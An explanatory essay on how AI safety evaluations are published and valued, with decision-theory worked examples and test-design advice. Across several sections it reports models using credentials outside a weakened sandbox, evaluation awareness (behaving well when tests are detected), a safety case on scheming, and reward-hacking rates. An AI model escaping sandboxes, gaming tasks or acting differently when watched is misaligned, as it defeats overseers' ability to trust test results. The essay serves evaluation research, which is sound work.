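# Published AI Safety Evaluations: What They Are For and When They Tell Us Something New

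## What gets published, and what it is for

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, whether it tends to do so unasked, or whether its safeguards stop it. AI developers, government institutes, academics and independent testing groups run such tests, mostly on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they publish some of the results. Companies cite those results when they release a model, and governments cite them when they write rules.

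The practice is new. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, began in 2022 as Beth Barnes's one-person project, just after she left the developer OpenAI. In *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, TIME's profile of METR when it had 20 employees, Barnes warned that lawmakers and executives might be relying entirely on tests that did not yet exist. Many tests exist now, but it is still hard to say which of the published results are informative.

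### Three kinds of evaluation

Most of the examples here come from a single release, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) both describe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

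A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Anthropic took 1,829 software flaws that other people had already found and published, and counted how many each model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, which is the right setting for this kind of test because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

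A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without being asked. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without getting out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, and 39% for Mythos 5.

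A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections hold. Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. Testers attack such protections with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, a practice known as red-teaming, and record what gets through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, where a jailbreak is any trick that gets past a model's protections. Safeguards also err by blocking harmless work. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic maintains that the protection is as strong as before. The second claim is needed because weaker classifiers would also block fewer requests.

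CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also distinguishes tests of a model's output alone from tests of what people can do with that output. A model may produce an accurate laboratory protocol that anyone could also find on the internet. To learn whether the model helps, researchers run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Even then, the measurement is a proxy. Nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack, so testers measure things like accuracy on biology questions or the hours a volunteer needs to draft a plan, and someone must then argue from those results to the real danger.

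### How a result reaches a release decision

Developers publish most results in system cards, the reports they often release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the usual sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, on threat modelling, and on safeguards. Outside evaluators also contribute results. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Some outside evaluators publish their own reports in full, and academics publish tests of models already on the market.

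A capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protections, connects the test to the decision. The developer sets the threshold in advance in a safety policy, then tests each new model and judges whether it has reached that level. If it has, the developer adds the protections before release or holds the model back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

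OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has levels named High and Critical in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated all three versions of the model as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but below High in self-improvement. It fitted the safeguards to each version's abilities. Models launched on the same day can receive different ratings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, and rated both Critical for cybersecurity.

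Companies sometimes add safeguards to a model even when tests have not shown that it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

This reverses an older argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* recounts that developers used to justify releases by their models' inability, reasoning that a model that could not pass a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a weapon. But models reached human level on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its publication in 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. At about that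 time Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year, and the safeguards of 2025 suggest that he was roughly right about biology. Once a developer can no longer claim that its model is incapable, it has to show that its countermeasures work, so the case for release depends much more on safeguard evaluations.

### Four purposes

The most obvious reason to publish an evaluation is to inform a decision. A regulator drafting a rule, or a hospital choosing a supplier, needs a clear finding, judged against a criterion, in time to use it. Publication informs decisions made outside the company that developed the system, because by the time the system card appears, the company has already seen the results and made its own release decision.

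Some publications aim to add to scientific knowledge and aren't tied to a particular release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one from November 2026, in which Anthropic argued that tests built on single prompts and refusal rates can miss harm that emerges only as a conversation develops. Other publications give warnings. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Still others aim to assure customers, regulators or the public that someone has checked the product and found it acceptable. In a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI presented the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

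One document usually has to serve several of these purposes, and the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, from September 2026, serves all four. It reports Anthropic's decision to treat the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones, and to keep the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to earlier models. For the scientifically curious, it adds that Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. As a warning, it reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. For assurance, it gives the overall judgement that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) remains low.

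These purposes require different content. Assurance, for example, usually relies on comparison with the previous model. Anthropic rates the cyber safeguards of Opus 5.5 as "comparably robust" to those of Fable 5.1. That is enough for a customer already content with Fable 5.1, but a regulator who has never seen a figure for Fable 5.1 learns only that two unknown quantities are about equal.

The sandbox test shows the same difficulty when a result is used as a warning. Researchers weakened the sandbox and made escape the only way to finish most tasks because they wanted to see as much of the behaviour as possible, which is sensible experimental design. Reported without that context, the 21% becomes a headline about a model that breaks out of its confinement one time in five, even though the test did not measure how often the model escapes in ordinary use.

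The length of system cards is also a problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of a long series of system card reviews, Mowshowitz (2026) skips much of the material, remarking that it has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect. Someone investigating an accident two years later would want those pages. Scientists want to know the method, and cards often fall short there. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that details of how developers reached their results can be scant.

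### When a publication is informative

As a working definition, a publication is informative for a reader if the result could have come out differently, the reader did not already know it, and a different result would have changed what the reader believes or does.

A test can look rigorous and still fail the first condition. When every recent model scores near the maximum on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme), another high score is predictable. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a subtler failure. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will get a clean result whether or not it would misbehave elsewhere. Evaluation awareness could explain the fall from 21% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.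 Anthropic concedes that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also relies on other evidence, including monitoring during training and outside testing. Still, the sandbox test gave a figure of 39% for an earlier model, so it can certainly produce a bad result.

System cards are most open to criticism on the third condition. In the biology section of the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic described an exercise in which expert teams wrote plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans written with Opus 5.5, yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but objects to the reasoning, because nobody outside the company can tell how high a number would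 have triggered the threshold. Readers don't know whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough, so they can learn something about the model from the exercise but cannot tell how it affected the decision.

Mowshowitz gives a better example in the same review. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 card, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had argued in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but Mowshowitz considers that model reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2, so he uses the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. He would have had little to object to if the estimate had been 1.2. The publication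 therefore met all three conditions for him, whether or not it influenced Anthropic.

Because the definition depends on the reader, the same page can be news to some people and not to others. Mowshowitz has read dozens of cards and can predict most of what the next one will contain, but an official who took up the subject last month cannot. A result that specialists have known for a year may therefore be new to the official and change a draft rule.

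Repeating a test can teach people something even if they know the first result, because first results are sometimes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the scores of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who had repeated the test before then would have had a fair chance of discovering that the scores were wrong. A repeat that agrees with the original is also useful if the people running it could have got a different result and would have published it.

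### The position in late 2026

Who repeats the test, and on what terms, has become a public question. Much testing still happens inside the companies, but developers increasingly point to outside evaluators. In late September the heads of six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory.

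Researchers who work on evaluations acknowledge their limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks that nobody can yet properly evaluate even the simplest AI systems, and that accuracy gets worse as systems grow more complex. But the results still have value. Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence, which comes from evaluations, that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

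Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that it had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often requires 20 or more business days.

The other complaint is that evaluators are not independent enough. Anthropic has given evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access much like an employee's, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to sell its AI tools to businesses. METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed free use of their products, an office building shared with some of their staff, and close personal relationships between its people and theirs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators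 for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. These evaluators would be hard to replace. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point in their careers.

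## Working out what a result would be worth before running the test

There are few evaluators and they have little time, so someone has to choose which tests to run. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to choose based on the value of information, which is how much a decision should improve, on average, if the person making it sees the result first. An evaluator can estimate this value before running a test, and the estimate is sometimes zero.

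### Starting from the decision

The first step is to write down the decision and who will make it, the options open to that person, how likely they think the danger is now, the results the test could give, and which result would make them choose differently. The last is the hardest, and Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5.2 left it out. It is best settled before anyone has seen the score, because afterwards there is a temptation to set the bar just above that score.

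An evaluation can inform decisions other than whether to release a model. *From More to Better* (2026), which concerns experiments on digital products, recommends that every evaluation have a clear role in decision-making. That role can be modest. For example, a test of one debugging task may help developers fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether that weakness should also delay the launch depends on how often users encounter it and how much harm it does. A rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even when average quality has improved.

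Starting from the decision also affects the choice of test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a publicly owned rail operator considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. Before choosing a metric, the operator lists its decision points, such as whether to run a pilot, and the uncertainties that bear on them. One manager wants to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework. No benchmark score measures this, so finding out requires watching the tool in use.

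### The formula

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the general method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it for engineers in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free information. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell traces Good's result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

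Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, write the formula in terms of losses, which suits decisions about safety. In slightly simpler notation it is:

V = minₐ L(a) − Σᵣ P(r) × minₐ L(a | r)

V is the value of the test, a is an action the decision-maker could take, and r is a result the test could give. L(a) is the expected loss from action a on present beliefs, which is the loss in each possible case multiplied by the probability of that case, summed over all cases. L(a | r) is the same sum after result r has changed the probabilities. P(r) is the probability of result r. minₐ means the smallest loss over all available actions, and Σᵣ means the sum over all possible results.

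The first term is the expected loss of someone who must choose now, and the second is the expected loss of someone who can see the result before choosing. The difference can't be negative, because a person who sees the result can always ignore it.

How far a result changes the probabilities depends on the accuracy of the test. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of danger:

P(danger | r) = P(danger) × P(r | danger) / P(r)

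Here P(danger) is the probability of danger before the test, and P(r | danger) is the probability that a dangerous model would produce result r.

No test can have a higher V than a perfect one, which reveals the truth every time. Jackson and colleagues also subtract from V the cost of collecting the data, expressed in the same units as the losses. A test is worth running only if the remainder is positive.

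### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Adding safeguards would do 10 units of harm, counting expense, delay and blocked requests, and for simplicity we assume they remove the danger completely. Releasing a safe model without safeguards would do no harm.

Without a test, the developer expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 by releasing without safeguards, and is certain to lose 10 by using them. Safeguards are the better choice, so the expected loss without a test is 10. The developer should use safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, which is the loss from using them (10) divided by the harm they prevent (100).

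Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary models like this one.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Of the 340 models the test flags, 180 (53%) are dangerous, so the developer adds safeguards, at a loss of 10 per model. Of the 660 models that pass, only 20 (3%) are dangerous, so the developer releases them without safeguards and expects to lose about 3.03 on each. The average expected loss per model is 0.34 × 10 + 0.66 × 3.03 = 5.4. Without the test it was 10, so the test is worth 4.6 per model.

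With a perfect test, the developer would add safeguards only in the 20% of cases where the model is dangerous, for an expected loss of 2. A perfect test is therefore worth 8, and no test can be worth more than that for this decision.

As *Beyond expected values* (2023) shows for environmental decisions, the value of a test is the average, over its possible results, of what each result adds to the decision. In this example the alarm adds nothing, because the developer would have used safeguards anyway. A pass saves 10 − 3.03, or about 7, and has a 66% chance of occurring, so the test is worth about 4.6. All of that value comes from justifying the release of some models without safeguards, so it depends on how far the developer can trust a pass.

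### When a pass means less than it seems

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation, such as poor prompts or too few attempts, can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose it lowers the share of dangerous models caught in the example to 50%, while the test still clears 80% of safe ones. Then 100 dangerous models and 640 safe ones pass, so the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 100/740, or 13.5%.

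The pass is still evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 13.5%. But safeguards are the better choice whenever that chance is above 10%. The developer would use them after either result, so the test is worth nothing.

A firm that releases the model without safeguards because of that pass does worse than a firm that never tested. It loses 10 in the 26% of cases where the alarm sounds and 100 in the 10% of cases where a dangerous model slips through, for an expected loss of 2.6 + 10 = 12.6. It does worse because of false reassurance, meaning a result that shows no danger when danger exists. A firm can make this mistake without being reckless. If it believes the catch rate is still 90%, it will put the remaining danger at 3% and think it is following the formula.

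This example does not contradict Good's theorem, because the firm does not meet the theorem's assumptions. As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, the theorem assumes that the decision-maker is certain to update correctly on the result and then choose the best action. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) places the same restriction on Raiffa and Schlaifer's formula. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss if someone uses it optimally. The test is therefore worth 4.6 to a user who meets these assumptions, but a real company may gain less from it or even lose.

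An evaluator would have to guess the test's catch rate, because nobody has 1,000 models known to be dangerous on which to measure it. But the evaluator can calculate how high the catch rate must be for a pass to justify an unguarded release. With the other figures fixed, it must be above about 64%. People who could never agree on an exact catch rate may still agree that a hurried test catches fewer than two in three dangerous models.

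The same calculation gives the value of extra testing time. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. If extra days raised the catch rate in the example from 70% to 90%, they would be worth 3.6, and the developer should grant them whenever the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

### Tests with no value for the decision

According to Skyrms, free information has zero value only if every result would lead to the same action or the decision-maker is already certain of the result.

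Every recent model scores near the maximum on a saturated benchmark, so another high score is almost certain before the test is run. Seeing that score hardly changes any belief, and the two sides of the formula nearly cancel out.

The other case is harder to spot, because the result may be surprising and still not change the developer's decision. The example test, with its 90% catch rate, has value only for a developer who starts with a chance of danger between about 2.4% and 47%. Below that range, even an alarm leaves the chance of danger under 10%, so the developer releases unguarded regardless. Above it, even a pass leaves the chance over 10%. The test is worth most, 6.3, to a developer who starts at exactly 10% and can't decide.

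People who agree about the test can still disagree about whether to run it, because they disagree about the stakes. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 instead of 100, the developer needs safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A pass still leaves a 3% chance, so the test, previously worth 4.6, is now worth nothing. It would have to catch about 97% of dangerous models before a pass could change the choice. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out danger were in a similar position.

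A test's value also depends on earlier results. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* distinguishes the value of data judged in advance from the value of new data once older data are in. Suppose the model in the example has already passed the good test, and a second evaluator proposes another test that is equally accurate and has independent errors. The second test is worth only about 0.5, compared with 4.6 for the first. If the model has already set off the alarm, the second test is worth nothing, and the evaluator would need a better one, because even a pass would leave a 12% chance that the model is dangerous.

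A result can also change nothing because nobody can act on it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the theory to firms that test AI agents already in use and can repair their faults. They prove that a finding is worth zero exactly when the best repair is the same whatever the finding. This is true of a firm with no engineers to spare, and also of one that can repair everything for free, because it will repair everything anyway. But a firm with two faults and time to repair one gains a good deal from knowing which is worse. Zhang and Esposito conclude that nobody can judge the evaluation budget separately from the repair budget.

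They also estimated how long a result stays useful, using 2,611 recorded job interviews that one company's AI interviewer conducted between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability drifted even between software updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current state was as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update. The estimate is imprecise because it reflects a few sudden shifts in a single product. A fixed set of model weights may also drift less. Still, a result can lose its value if the decision comes too late.

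### Decisions that nobody has named yet

Researchers reasonably object that much research turns out to help with decisions nobody had in mind when it began, and that funding only tests with a named decision would have stopped a lot of useful science.

The formula can include later decisions if someone describes them roughly. Suppose a test costs 1 and is worth nothing to the current release, but a regulator has a 30% chance of using the result next year in a decision where it saves 4. The test's expected value is 1.2, so it is worth running. The 30% is a guess, but a critic can dispute it more easily than a claim that the research may prove useful some day.

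When nobody can describe the decision a result would inform, new data can still be valued by how much it should reduce the variance of an estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues did this for estimates of how many people in the United Kingdom have HIV, which inform many policies, by treating the variance as the loss. An evaluator could do the same for the size of a model's effect on novices, which suits a study meant to describe the effect rather than test for one. Because a reduction in variance can't be converted into money or harm, this method can rank studies but can't show that any of them is worth its cost.

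We can also sometimes compare tests without naming a decision. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that some tests are at least as valuable as others to every rational decision-maker, whatever the decision. A test has this advantage over another if it catches more dangerous models and also clears more safe ones. But if one test catches more dangerous models and the other clears more safe ones, the ranking usually depends on the decision.

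The formula can't include an option that does not exist yet. Skyrms notes that Good's proof assumes the same actions are available before and after the experiment. Research that leads someone to invent a new safeguard breaks this assumption, and the safeguard may be worth more than any of the original options. The proof also assumes that the experiment doesn't change the world. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a comedy film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Publishing a benchmark can similarly spoil it if its questions end up in the next model's training data.

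So the reply justifies some research that isn't tied to a decision, but on its own it would justify almost any test. A researcher who relies on it should at least name the estimate the study will narrow or the kind of decision it may one day inform.

### A safety case with an unclear purpose

Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a published evaluation informed a decision. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used tests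 to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of these requirements.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case but could not establish whether it had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research. Google DeepMind had cited the safety case in the model card, next to a statement that an experimental version of the model had not reached an alert threshold, which suggests it played a role in the release. But in a later version of its safety framework, the company described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and the relevant capability levels as illustrative.

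The reviewers then each considered what the document might have been for and collected 14 possible purposes. These included supporting a release, providing a baseline for tracking later models, offering a template for future safety cases, shaping industry standards, and heading off regulation. They are guesses by reviewers who had only limited contact with the company. Several would be useful only in later decisions, so the safety case could have been worth writing even if it played no part in the release.

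The purpose of an evaluation determines how strong the evidence has to be. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in deployment. That evidence is respectable for exploratory research but weak for a decision about severe harm. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. If severe harm can happen that way, even an accurate test of stealth would miss part of the danger.

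The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison Bayes' rule uses. They gave no numbers in their main text because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did the work found the exercise valuable but did not find its output directly useful.

The reviewers also wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Google DeepMind had extended its conclusion to immediate successors within four months, but did not tie the four-month limit to anything measurable. Developers work hard to improve planning and awareness of context because customers want them, and these same abilities could undermine the argument. Unless the safety case states what result would overturn its conclusion, a reader cannot tell when to stop relying on it.

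Some of the same people have since proposed a remedy in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They ask decision-makers to write out the decision, its context and the reasons for framing it that way, alongside the safety argument. They tried this on a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products, and found that the writing changed both the decision and the design of the system. Because this was a role-playing exercise, it provides some evidence that the method is workable, but no evidence that it leads to better decisions in a real company.

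### What the international guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to ask evaluators for part of this. The main guidance is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in 2026 for outside evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

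Under the guidance, evaluators specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything, and refer to this in their report. They start with the reason for the evaluation. Next they define the construct, the specific ability they want to measure, and state what the definition leaves out. Then they consider construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it claims to measure. When choosing among existing benchmarks, they check for saturation.

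These steps would have answered the reviewers' question about the Gemini safety case, but they are not a full decision analysis. The network's examples of reasons for an evaluation are comparing the capabilities of different models and assessing a model's cyber misuse risk. An evaluator could adopt either without knowing who will use the result or what score would lead them to act differently. The guidance on business objectives comes closer. A company that screens job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and should choose its measure accordingly. Evaluators face the same trade-off between catching dangerous models and clearing safe ones, and they can resolve it only by comparing the consequences of the two errors.

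The network's document covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes propensity and safeguard evaluations, uplift trials and the interpretation of results.

Its glossary, however, describes a practice that would fill much of the gap. As the network describes preregistration, researchers agree on their objectives and approach before collecting data, and they review and approve draft reports of the results before starting work on the model. An evaluator who drafts one report for a passing result and another for an alarming one will soon see whether the two lead to different recommendations.

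## Designing model tests that can give a new and credible result

Once an evaluator knows which result would change a decision, they need to design a test that could produce it. They must choose what to measure, how hard to push the model, how many cases to run and how to score them. A mistake in any of these choices can make the result predictable, or make a surprising result hard to believe.

### Choosing the measure

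A benchmark can become saturated, with every model near the maximum score, soon after it appears. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, and that the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to remain difficult for AI for at least several years. Within months, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to an OpenAI announcement cited in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release by the technology firm noze.

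A saturated test of a dangerous ability still shows that the ability exists, but it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. Developers often need to know that when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test that is not yet saturated. Irregular worked with OpenAI to run FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and a later model could still score much higher.

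A test can also be contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers got into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Old vulnerabilities are a likely source of contamination because people write about them publicly. The rebuilt version may also be harder, so we can't attribute the whole 61-point drop to memory. The 39% is still better evidence of whether the model can attack unfamiliar software.

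The usual remedy is to keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check them. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a few retired questions or by letting a second group inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement.

A test can have fresh questions and a good spread of scores but still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether many safety benchmarks were really measuring general ability, as they suspected. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then gave each model one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that best summarises many related scores. That score accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. Finally, they compared the models'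 ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Measured safety correlated with capability at about 0.8 on both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. The correlation was nearly −0.9 on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge where a lower score counts as safer. More capable models therefore looked safer on the first two benchmarks and more dangerous on WMDP. Benchmarks like the first two make it easy to present an improvement in general ability as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing.

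The correlations come from models that are now old, but anyone can repeat the method on new ones. A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, since users benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. But a higher score on it is poor evidence of safety work, because a more capable model would probably have scored higher without any extra safety work. Comparing a model with others of similar ability gives better evidence. A low correlation proves little by itself, because random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

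Later reviews found the weakness to be widespread. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks claimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, the Future of Life Institute found that more companies were running their own evaluations of severe risks, but it judged those evaluations narrow in scope and weak in validity.

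### A test on which models differ

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a reward hacking test on which models still differ widely. Reward hacking means using a loophole to get a good score without doing the intended work. NIST, the US standards agency, links the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a training task has a loophole, the model may learn to use it.

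Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results that opened in late 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates at the high end, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model's developer would not have been enough to predict its score, since two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%. The test therefore gives a customer choosing an agent information that a benchmark every model passes could not.

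But the percentages depend on how tempting the loopholes are. The academic *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives models multi-step tasks with tools, in which they can take shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates across 13 models ranged only from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Neither benchmark measures how often a model cheats in ordinary use. If both ranked the same models in roughly the same order, that would be good evidence that they measure a common tendency.

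It also matters who pays for the tracker. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. However, some of the developers it ranks are also its customers. Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in the reward-hacking test.

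That doesn't show the ranking is wrong. Google's Gemini 4 models did best on another of the tracker's tests, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent contamination. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the tests, which makes Gray Swan's commercial ties matter more.

### What a success or a failure proves

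If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude from this that evaluations establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI.

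They argue that a failed attempt sets an upper bound on a model's ability only if the evaluator got the best performance the model is capable of, and that no principled method exists for telling whether that has happened. Further training, better tools or a new way of prompting could turn the failure into a success. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in a cybersecurity benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

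Elicitation still makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, when it ran with context-management features that OpenAI designed. As noze points out, it scored about 63% on the standard set-up.

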